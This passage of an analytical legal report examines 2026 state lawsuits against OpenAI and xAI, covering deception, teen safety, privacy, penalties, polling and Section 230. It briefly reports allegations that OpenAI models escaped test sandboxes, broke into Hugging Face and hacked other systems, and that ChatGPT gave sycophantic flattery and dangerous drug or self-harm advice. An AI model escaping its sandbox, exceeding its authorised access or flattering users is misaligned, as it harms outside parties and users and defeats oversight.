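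The claim that OpenAI hid these features is more doubtful. The company published an explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy in May 2025, and anyone who uses ChatGPT can see that it says "I" and expresses sympathy. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act also requires more proof when the alleged deception is an omission, because the state must show that the company left out a material fact intending others to rely on the omission. OpenAI has described the flattery in its 2025 update as an unintended result of training. A memo recommending more flattery because it kept people subscribed would be strong evidence against that account, but the coverage of the suits mentions none.

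### An unsafe product and unlicensed advice

Arizona's broadest unfairness claim is that OpenAI designed an inherently dangerous and addictive product without adequate age verification or testing. Much of the reported evidence comes from other people's lawsuits. Iowa's petition, for example, cites parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, and others whose teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that they say ChatGPT told him was safe (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

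These cases show how serious the injury can be, which matters for an unfairness claim. But the states cannot prove an allegation by repeating it from another lawsuit. They will need the families' testimony, the conversation logs, and experts who can say whether a better safeguard would have made a difference.

The word "inherently" makes the claim harder to win. Bernard and Hendrix find that the complaints concentrate on physical danger, including suicide, violence and bad medical advice, but also cover poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. A state that attacks the whole product lets OpenAI weigh all of the product's benefits against these harms. A narrower claim would avoid much of this problem. If the unfair practice is letting 13-year-olds have long conversations about self-harm, ChatGPT's value to adult programmers is irrelevant.

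Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the suit at the Iowa Capitol with her counterparts from Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia. She cited a Politico interview in which Sam Altman said that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers, and she said that the attorneys general refused to do so. The quotation was effective at a news conference but may do less damage to OpenAI in court, because the usual test of unfairness also allows some harm if the benefits outweigh it. It would hurt more if the states found that OpenAI had identified a particular danger, could have reduced it cheaply and chose not to.

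Arizona also calls it unfair to offer "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice. The alleged drug advice is the most serious example in the coverage. Pennsylvania had an easier case against Character Technologies in May, because a character allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The reports on the October suits do not describe ChatGPT making such a claim, so Arizona may have to argue that giving the advice is unfair even if the chatbot does not claim to be licensed.

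That argument is hard to make, since books and websites give medical and legal information without a licence. OpenAI can also argue that many people who ask ChatGPT about a symptom would otherwise have asked nobody. The accounting part looks weakest, because most states let people without an accountant's licence give tax advice for money. To show that the advice is "often" wrong, Arizona will need an error rate, preferably one that compares ChatGPT with what its users would have consulted instead.

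### Undisclosed testing failures

Finally, Arizona alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models, and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. The evidence includes OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach. According to Stanciuc, the states also allege that OpenAI's agents hacked other companies and government systems.

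OpenAI's admissions make the breach fairly easy to prove. Proving that the company hid it is harder, since OpenAI admitted responsibility within days of Hugging Face's disclosure. Arizona has a better argument about the warning signs from late May, which OpenAI first described publicly in late August. The state would still have to show that someone choosing a chatbot in June would have cared about them.

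Iowa's complaint has a separate count for the testing of autonomous agents, so a judge could dismiss that count and leave the claims about children intact. If the count survives, Iowa can demand documents about OpenAI's test environments without having to explain how they relate to teenagers.

Iowa's count is difficult because the state's statute covers practices "in connection with the lease, sale, or advertisement" of merchandise, and OpenAI never sold the model that broke into Hugging Face. Iowa could argue that companies test models in order to sell them, or that OpenAI's advertising implied that it tested them safely. The advertising argument could draw on the public assurances about testing that the California Attorney General's Office alleges in its November complaint. If Iowa can identify such an assurance, its count would become a fairly ordinary deception claim.

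### Where the states go further

Arkansas makes the widest range of claims. Besides deception, it alleges negligence, public nuisance and defective design, much as Florida did in June. Those last three claims could succeed even if no advertisement was false. Stanciuc, relaying Reuters, implies that all eight states alleged a public nuisance, but Zweifel-Keegan attributes the common-law claims only to some states, such as Arkansas. Zweifel-Keegan's account is probably more precise because it compares the complaints individually.

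Arkansas also sues under its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, accusing OpenAI of ignoring the act when it collected, used and kept young people's data. Zweifel-Keegan quotes two examples: collecting personal information for targeted advertising, and collecting information that doesn't fit the context of the service. The first will be difficult to prove if OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as under 18, as the company says. Arkansas might then have to rely on cases where OpenAI mistook teenagers for adults.

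The second example raises the question of how much of a conversation a chatbot company may collect and keep. A teenager who asks for help with an essay and ends up describing a family crisis has supplied far more information than the homework needed. Arkansas could argue that OpenAI should not keep it. OpenAI could reply that the conversation is the service, and that it can't answer a message without collecting it. That is a good defence for collecting the message to answer it, but a weaker one for keeping a copy for months or using it in training. In any case, the claim is limited because the act took effect on 1 July 2026, only 15 weeks before Arkansas sued.

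Montana's privacy claim may be the best fit for the states' complaints about engagement. The state alleges that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise location data without consent and used dark patterns to undermine users' choices. Montana's consumer privacy law bars companies from using a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use without consent, which must come from a parent or guardian if the minor is a child.

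Under this provision, Montana can concentrate on whether the feature prolonged use and whether OpenAI had consent, whereas an ordinary unfairness claim would require the state to show that extra time on ChatGPT injured somebody. An experiment showing that teenagers stayed 20% longer when ChatGPT ended its answers with a question might be enough to prove that the feature prolonged use. Agreeing to general terms of use doesn't count as consent under the Montana law, so OpenAI probably can't rely on a box that the teenager ticked at sign-up. Knowledge is again the weakest part of the state's case. The protections for minors apply when a company knows that a user is a minor or wilfully disregards it, and Montana will have to show which of the two was true of OpenAI. An age-prediction system might help the state here, because it records what the company believed about each user's age.

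Nebraska relies on three statutes, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Two are consumer laws, and the third is its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which took effect in January 2026. Like Montana's law, the act lets the state challenge design choices directly. But both are much newer than the consumer statutes, so the judges will have few earlier decisions to follow.

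Iowa also asks for higher penalties for harm to older people. It alleges in its petition that OpenAI actively targets seniors, and cites the company's AI skills events for older adults as an example. Teaching older people to use ChatGPT isn't harmful in itself and may be a public service, but the events do suggest that OpenAI wanted older customers and could have anticipated their needs. Iowa will still need evidence that the company deceived or injured some of them.

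### How penalties add up

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). This is the maximum under the Arkansas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and the state asked for the same amount in its case against Roblox and Discord (UALR Public Radio, 2026). The total depends mostly on what the court counts as one violation.

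Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had run 12 advertisements in Arkansas promising that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Suppose also that 5,000 teenagers signed up after seeing the ads, and that ChatGPT sent them 200,000 messages that broke the promise.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each advertisement | 12 | $120,000 |
| Each user | 5,000 | $50 million |
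| Each message | 200,000 | $2 billion |

The conduct is the same in every row, but the largest total is more than 16,000 times the smallest. Paying the smallest would barely affect OpenAI's finances, while the largest would alarm its investors.

Each way of counting violations suits a different claim. If the unlawful act is a false advertisement, it is natural to count advertisements, though the state can argue that the company deceived every person who saw one. If the unlawful act is a dangerous answer, the state can count messages, but it would have to show that 200,000 messages were unlawful, probably by having experts grade a random sample and persuading the judge to extend the result to the rest.

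An Arkansas court has calculated penalties this way before. In 2012 a judge penalised a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary over its marketing of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal. Under the deceptive-practices act, he counted 4,569 letters to doctors at $2,500 each, or about $11.4 million. Under a separate Medicaid fraud law, he counted almost 239,000 prescriptions at $5,000 each, or about $1.2 billion. The state's supreme court threw out both penalties in 2014 for reasons other than how he counted violations. Even the trial judge charged only a quarter of the $10,000 maximum for each letter, so calculations based on the maximum may overstate what a court would impose.

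In Iowa, the number of users would matter much less. The state's Consumer Fraud Act allows up to $40,000 per violation, four times the Arkansas maximum, but repeating a course of conduct to more than one person doesn't by itself make it several violations. If a court treated the 12 invented advertisements as one course of conduct, the maximum would be $40,000. The additional penalty for harming an older person is at most $5,000 per violation, so it might add little. Iowa therefore has more to gain from a court order than from penalties, unless it can identify many distinct unlawful practices.

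### Demands to restrict new models

The states also want court orders that change how ChatGPT works and make OpenAI delete data. The most ambitious demand, from Arkansas, concerns unreleased models. The state wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026).

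Reports disagree about how many states want to restrict self-improving models. Katz names only Arkansas, although the article's summary refers to "some states". Stanciuc attributes the demand to the states as a group. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) says that some of the legal demands would restrict such models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. The safest reading is that Arkansas, and perhaps several of the other states, made the demand.

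A judge would have to define "self-improving" before OpenAI could obey the order. A narrow definition would cover a model that changes its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without human approval. A broad definition could also cover a model that writes code for training its successor, and that definition would affect a lot of routine work at an AI developer.

The condition about human values is harder still. Researchers have tests for particular kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or breaking out of a sandbox, but no accepted test shows that a model is aligned in general. An order requiring such proof might in practice be a ban, even though the states present it as a condition. An order to monitor every test, cut off its internet access and report escapes within a day would be much easier to enforce, and it would address the conduct the states complain about.

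Judges also normally design an injunction to stop the violation the state has proved. If Arkansas proves only that OpenAI exaggerated the safety of its tests, the obvious remedy is to make the company stop exaggerating or test as it promised, rather than restrict development. The state's public nuisance claim would provide a better basis for restricting development, because it is about danger to the public. Florida made a similar request in September, so Arkansas is not alone in thinking a state court could grant one.

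Idaho justifies going so far by citing "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in its complaint, as quoted by Stanciuc. If that is right, a promise to label the chatbot more carefully would hardly be adequate. But consumer law mostly deals with injuries that a state can show have happened or are likely, and a county judge may be reluctant to rule on the future of civilisation in a case about deceptive marketing. The passage could even distract from the more concrete evidence about children.

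Not all of the attorneys general seem to want AI development to stop. Nebraska's Mike Hilgers said that the United States "must win the race for artificial intelligence", but that developers cannot deceive customers in their rush for market share (Adams, 2026, *Nebraska Attorney General sues OpenAI, creator of ChatGPT, for harming children*). Someone with that view could support the claims about advertising and still hesitate over a halt to model development. The demand for a halt may therefore be one of the first things the states give up in a negotiation.

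### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's response on 14 and 15 October dealt mainly with teenagers. The company pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and acknowledged that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri also repeated an objection from Florida's case, that state policies should cover the whole industry.

Levy reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian. This only partly answers the charge that ChatGPT was open to everybody. Arizona's complaint is about inadequate age verification, and a rule requiring permission protects a child only if somebody checks that the parent gave it.

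OpenAI also says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. This is evidence that most teenagers aren't addicted to it, but a few still could be. If 99 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes. The states' worst cases would all be among the heaviest users, so it would be more useful to know how many teenagers spend several hours a day on ChatGPT and what they talk about.

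OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, building skills or productivity. This supports its argument about benefits but doesn't rule out other uses, since a teenager who asks for help with algebra can also confide in the chatbot. In their lawsuit, the Raine parents allege that their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

In the published parts of its reply, OpenAI does not answer the allegations about medical advice for adults or about escaped agents. The company doesn't have to address every allegation in a press statement, but it will have to respond to each claim in court if the cases proceed.

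### Later suits and the June investigation

Others also took action against OpenAI that week. On 13 October, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over the company's acquisition of children's data. The next day, lawyers from Tech Justice Law and other firms filed four suits in San Francisco for people who say that OpenAI's products harmed them. Also on 14 October, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long, for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. An employee's sworn testimony in a family's case may help the states decide whom to question in their own.

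Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in a Texas court later in October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state alleges ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, in violation of consumer-protection law. California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. Including Florida's, states have filed at least 11 suits against OpenAI.

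None of the main reports on the October suits links them to the investigation that New York's subpoena revealed in June. Zweifel-Keegan names Florida's lawsuit and the August letter about Hugging Face as the forerunners. The letter is more clearly connected to the suits, because Iowa led it and six of the eight states that sued, all but Arizona and West Virginia, had signed it.

None of the reported evidence appears to come from the June subpoena, either. It consists mostly of chat logs, whistleblower accounts, private lawsuits and OpenAI's own admissions, all of which the states could have obtained without New York's help. Some of the eight states may belong to the June coalition, whose full membership is not public, but that would not mean their lawsuits resulted from its investigation.

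## How widely the states are acting, and the claim of a backlash

*OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal calling the June subpoena "the latest in a series of legal actions by states" against AI companies. Other outlets connected it to a growing backlash against AI. The Journal's description is accurate, but a growing backlash is harder to establish. On the longest-running poll question, Americans' worries about AI jumped in 2023 and have barely changed since.

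### Actions against other AI companies

The table lists the main public actions by state attorneys general against AI companies other than OpenAI and Character Technologies. It includes two companies, Snap and Earnest, that use AI in a product but aren't mainly AI developers.

| Date | Action | Law | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Vermont sues Clearview AI over facial recognition | Consumer protection | Judge let most of the claims proceed |
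| September 2024 | Texas and Pieces Technologies, over accuracy claims | Consumer protection | Settlement, no payment |
| February 2025 | Texas investigates DeepSeek, a Chinese developer | Data privacy | Investigation opened |
| June 2025 | Utah sues Snap, partly over its My AI chatbot | Consumer protection, privacy | Suit filed |
| July 2025 | Massachusetts and Earnest, over AI screening of loan applicants | Consumer protection, fair lending | Settlement, $2.5 million |
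| July 2025 | Missouri demands records from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Consumer protection | Letters sent |
| August 2025 | Texas investigates Meta's AI Studio over mental-health claims | Consumer protection | Investigation opened |
| January 2026 | California investigates xAI over Grok's sexual images | Laws on intimate images and child abuse material | Order to stop |
| January 2026 | Arizona investigates Grok | Not reported | Investigation opened |
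| January 2026 | 35 attorneys general write to xAI | Laws on intimate images and child abuse material | Letter, not binding |
| November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon sue Elon Musk's companies over Grok | Consumer protection | Suits filed |

The Pieces case is the closest precedent for a deception claim about how well a model works. The company sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to warn customers about known harmful uses. An advertised error rate is much easier to check than a claim that a product is "safe", so the case may not help states much against companies that avoid publishing numbers.

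The Missouri letters show how far an attorney general can stretch the same law. Andrew Bailey, then the attorney general, suggested that the four companies might be deceiving consumers because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. This does not clearly involve a false statement about a product. The letters are also the only action in the table aimed at Google's chatbot. No state lawsuit against Google or Anthropic over a chatbot appears in the coverage of state enforcement, although both companies received the joint letters of 2025.

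State attorneys general have now clearly moved from investigating chatbot companies to suing them. States filed at least 15 suits in 2026 against companies that make chatbots: 11 against OpenAI, two against Character Technologies and the two over Grok. Utah's case against Snap is the only clear example from 2025. By May 2026, lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government already thought that attorneys general had moved "from inquiries to enforcement", which was a little early because states had filed only a handful of chatbot suits by then.

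The total overstates the breadth of the effort, because almost three-quarters of the suits have the same defendant. The eight suits that states filed on one day in October also share lawyers and long passages of text. Counting them as one case reduces the 2026 total to eight. Enforcement has produced few results so far. The two settlements in the table together brought in $2.5 million, all of it from a lender.

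Some offices are preparing to do more. California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Criterion AI (2026), a blog. Permanent staff would probably matter more than another joint letter, because most consumer-protection divisions have few people who can question an engineer about training data.

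### Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleges that in December 2025 the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images. People used them to "undress" photographs of women and children. The Illinois Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action From xAI* (2026), cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period.

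The states reacted within weeks. California opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). It then ordered the company to stop the alleged deepfake abuse and gave it five days to respond, according to ConsumerAffairs's *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. Arizona also opened an investigation, according to Cozen O'Connor's *AGs step up AI accountability*. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general asked xAI how it would stop Grok from making nonconsensual sexual images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on Musk's social network X control whether Grok can edit their content. The D.C. Attorney General's Office lists these demands in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*.

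The city of Baltimore filed the first government lawsuit in this group of cases in March. It sued xAI under the city's consumer-protection law, alleging that the company promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people (GigaLaw, *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*). Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November.

OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) gives the most detail on Virginia's complaint. The state alleges that:

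- the company marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity
- its published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean someone is under age
- X made false or misleading statements in January about changes that would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes, when users could still do this through a separate app and website
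- limiting the image tools to paying users didn't stop the abuse but made it profitable

The claim about X's January statements looks strongest, because a court can check whether the app still made the images. The "spicy" marketing is harder for Virginia to use. It suggests that the company chose weak safeguards on purpose, which would support a claim of unfairness. But advertising a chatbot as willing to do what others refuse does not obviously lead customers to expect strict limits.

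Many of the people in the images had also never used Grok, so they weren't its consumers in the ordinary sense. Virginia instead treats people with X accounts as the consumers. The Virginia Attorney General's Office, in *Recent Press Releases* (2026), says the suit is for millions of Virginians whom X misled about whether "their data and images would be safe on the platform". This leaves out people without accounts who appeared in somebody else's upload, and they may have been harmed just as badly.

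Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits from the alleged conduct, and an order against further violations. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes the company's reply that such content is "abhorrent" and that it tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. Both states rely heavily on journalists' investigations, as Florida does in its case against OpenAI.

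### How many state AI laws?

States are also passing new laws, but one figure in the June coverage is almost certainly wrong. The ABA Journal, summarising the New York Times, reported that over 100 state laws bar young people from chatbots, which would be an average of more than two per state.

CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site, summarised the same Times story but described the total more broadly, as over 100 enacted state laws that ban chatbots for young users, require security testing and protect copyrighted work from AI training. This is much more plausible, and the narrower version looks like a shortened form of it. The broader version also contains an error, since it says states introduced only "dozens of bills" but enacted more than 100 laws.

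The National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks AI bills, counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. The Times's number may come from this count or a similar one for 2026. The conference's count includes laws that don't restrict AI companies, such as an Arkansas law on who owns AI-generated content, a North Dakota law against stalking people with AI-powered robots, and Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits the state's power to restrict computing.

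Laws about children's use of chatbots exist, but a ban is the most restrictive option. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. The governor vetoed a stricter bill the same day, which would have kept many such chatbots away from minors.

### Who called it a backlash

GigaLaw's *States Investigating OpenAI for Privacy Practices, Minor Safety* described the June investigation as "adding to a growing backlash over AI". GigaLaw briefly summarizes other outlets' stories, and this summary follows the Times's account so closely that the phrase probably came from the Times. The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, used the word "backlash" in its headline, *Growing backlash puts OpenAI in regulators' crosshairs* (2026). The article refers to children harming themselves, AI scams, lost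 jobs and threats to privacy.

Neither outlet cites a poll, and both use "backlash" for a mixture of public worry and official action. That makes the claim partly circular, because every new subpoena then counts as more backlash. The Associated Press was more careful, writing only that how governments should respond to AI "is becoming a big political issue" (*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026, as carried by ABC News).

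The useful version of the claim is that the public has turned against AI and that this is pushing the attorneys general to act.

### What the polls show

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. In one, a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

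The best evidence on the trend comes from Pew, a polling organisation, which has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The margin of error was 1.8 points.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
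|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's title for these figures, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), is accurate, but 14 of the 15 points of growth came between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Concern was as high in 2023, before any state had sued over a chatbot, as in 2026, when at least a dozen did.

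Other surveys do show views worsening in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become more negative after two years of improvement. Nearly four in ten now think it does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, including nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported that views were worsening. Opinion may well have worsened recently, though concern was already high. People who were always worried may also care more about the issue now. Pew's question wouldn't detect that, since it doesn't measure how much AI matters to them.

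Consumers are still using chatbots rather than boycotting them, though, and people can rely on a product while wanting oversight of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024 and that roughly one adult in four used a chatbot daily.

Pollsters get similar answers about the pace of AI even when they word the question differently. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* asked registered voters about the use of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) asked adults about its advance. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) asked about its development.

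| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | About 60% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | 64% | 8% |

These majorities cross party lines. In a second YouGov poll, which ended on the day Florida sued OpenAI, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC also found majorities in both parties.

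People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a particular law or lawsuit. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* comes closer to measuring support for legal action, finding that 60% wanted more regulation, including 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Navigator is a progressive project, and its question mentioned limiting AI's "potential negative impact on society". That wording probably led some people to say yes, so the agreement between the parties is more informative than the exact total.

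Fox found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Some of those voters may also distrust state governments, so the result does not necessarily mean they support state action. None of these polls included a question on whether attorneys general should sue AI companies. They show that suing is unlikely to be unpopular, but not that the public demanded it.

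### Why the attorneys general are acting

Documented harm is the simplest explanation, and it fits the timing of the early inquiries. California opened its Grok investigation within weeks of the new image tools, and 15 states wrote to OpenAI less than two weeks after it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. Harm explains the timing of the lawsuits less well. Virginia and Oregon signed the January letter to xAI, then waited ten months to sue, without any reported new scandal to prompt them.

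Many attorneys general also say that the federal government has left the job to them. When Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced his OpenAI investigation, he said, "I believe states have to act to protect their consumers," though he added that they should not hold back innovation. Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones joined a bipartisan effort to get Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, according to his office's *News Releases*. The claim of federal inaction is convincing for Congress but less so for federal agencies, since the FTC has reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

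Elections may have affected the timing of some announcements, but they don't explain the wave of cases. The October suits came 20 days before the November 2026 elections, and six of the eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska) were electing an attorney general. Arizona's Kris Mayes had won office in 2022 by only 280 votes. But 30 of the 50 states elected an attorney general that year, so a random group of eight would include about five, close to the actual six. California, Virginia and Oregon all sued after the election, and Virginia and Oregon had no race for attorney general in 2026.

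Party has more effect on which states join together. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists everyone who signed the January letter, and Zweifel-Keegan gives the party makeup of the August and October groups.

| Action in 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| January letter to xAI | 10 | 22 |
| August letter on the Hugging Face breach | 15 | 0 |
| All state suits against OpenAI | 9 | 2 |
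| November suits over Grok | 0 | 2 |

The January figures leave out three territories and count the District of Columbia with the Democrats. Two Democrats and two Republicans led that letter, according to Cozen O'Connor's *AGs demand xAI do more to stop Grok deepfakes*. The table omits the June coalition because most of its members are unknown.

Zweifel-Keegan sees a trend of Republican attorneys general suing technology platforms, especially over children, and the OpenAI cases fit it. Only Democrats have brought the two state suits over Grok, but two suits are too few to show that Republicans have gone easier on Musk, who spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign. Ten Republicans also signed the letter. Voters give neither party much reason to avoid the issue. In Navigator's poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more.

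The states' success against social media companies best explains why they moved from letters to lawsuits in the autumn of 2026. Meta agreed to its settlement on 26 August, and the eight states sued OpenAI seven weeks later with similar claims. That success can't explain the earliest cases, because Kentucky sued Character Technologies before any state had won a verdict against Meta. But by then attorneys general were used to working together in large groups. Forty-two of them sued Meta in 2023, and the Virginia Attorney General's Office reports that 42 also joined a July 2026 settlement over a data breach at the genetic-testing company 23andMe. A coalition of that size is therefore not a sign of unusual alarm about AI.

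Virginia is a small test of whether party or experience matters more. The state sued Meta under Attorney General Jason Miyares, a Republican, as Royal Examiner reported in *Attorney General Miyares Files Lawsuit Against Meta for Harming Youth Mental Health*. Jones, a Democrat, took over in January 2026 and secured $353 million for the state from that litigation. In *What Virginians Are Seeing*, published by the Virginia Attorney General's Office, he called the money "just the start of the fight to hold Big Tech accountable". He sued Musk's companies within three months after the Meta settlement.

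## Legal defences and federal limits on state action

No reported ruling has yet decided whether OpenAI broke a state's consumer-protection law. Judges have considered OpenAI's likely defences in families' lawsuits over chatbots and in state cases against social media companies. Most of those rulings came early in the cases, when judges must assume the allegations are true, so they show which claims can proceed but not which will win.

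### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The section also overrides conflicting state law, so an attorney general cannot avoid it by suing under a state statute.

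ChatGPT's answers probably don't count as information from somebody else, because the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as its provider. An AI company might argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, carries two replies: a chatbot can produce a falsehood that never appeared in its training data, and people who rearrange words they have read are still responsible for the result. These replies seem right for most of the conversations in the states' complaints. OpenAI would have a better argument where ChatGPT accurately quotes a web page.

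The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that courts had already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but it named no ruling. The decisions that come closest do not support the claim:

| Case | Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (federal, California) | December 2024 | A website that uses AI to moderate posts keeps its Section 230 protection |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | May 2025 | OpenAI won a defamation case over ChatGPT's false statement about a radio host, without raising Section 230 |
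| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal, Florida) | May 2025 | Most of a mother's claims over her son's suicide could proceed; the ruling did not address Section 230 |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (federal, California) | March 2026 | Whether Meta's AI tools contributed enough to advertisements to lose protection was a question of fact |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (federal, California) | April 2026 | A suit over a killing could continue alongside a similar one in state court |

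Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* confirms that the *Garcia* ruling did not address Section 230. Courthouse News reports that the *Lyons* ruling concerned only the overlap between the two cases. In *Walters*, OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but relied on ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company saw no reason to risk an unfavourable Section 230 ruling in a case it could win on other grounds.

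In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called it an issue of first impression, meaning that no court had settled it. The Next Web may have had the social media cases in mind. States have won several of those by suing over a platform's design and the company's own statements instead of its users' posts. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* calls this change of strategy a pivot from content to design.

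The most authoritative of these rulings is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). The state alleged that Meta designed Instagram to make children use it compulsively and misled the public about its safety. In April the court held that Section 230 did not bar these claims at that stage, because they concerned harm from Meta's own conduct. A Kentucky trial judge had reached the same conclusion about TikTok in February, in the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), and cited similar decisions from Vermont, Tennessee, Arkansas, Nevada and the District of Columbia.

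Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the Massachusetts court got it wrong. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, he objects that the judges interpreted the 1996 statute from scratch despite more than a thousand earlier decisions on it, which he takes as a sign that they wanted a particular result. A federal judge in California departed from the trend in September 2026, holding that Section 230 barred a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while scam apps filled it, although the plaintiffs may amend their complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

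The Google ruling probably won't help OpenAI much, because other companies made the scam apps, whereas OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's replies. The states can therefore argue against a Section 230 defence that both the replies and the safety claims are OpenAI's own.

Courts differ on whether a company can immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 protection. On 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held, in a case between California and Meta, that it cannot. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long, expensive cases before they can end them. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *section 230* archive that early dismissal was the law's main value. The Massachusetts court does allow an immediate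 appeal. The states suing OpenAI in their own courts will have their own rules, so even a weak Section 230 defence could delay one state's access to documents by a year without delaying another's.

### Free speech

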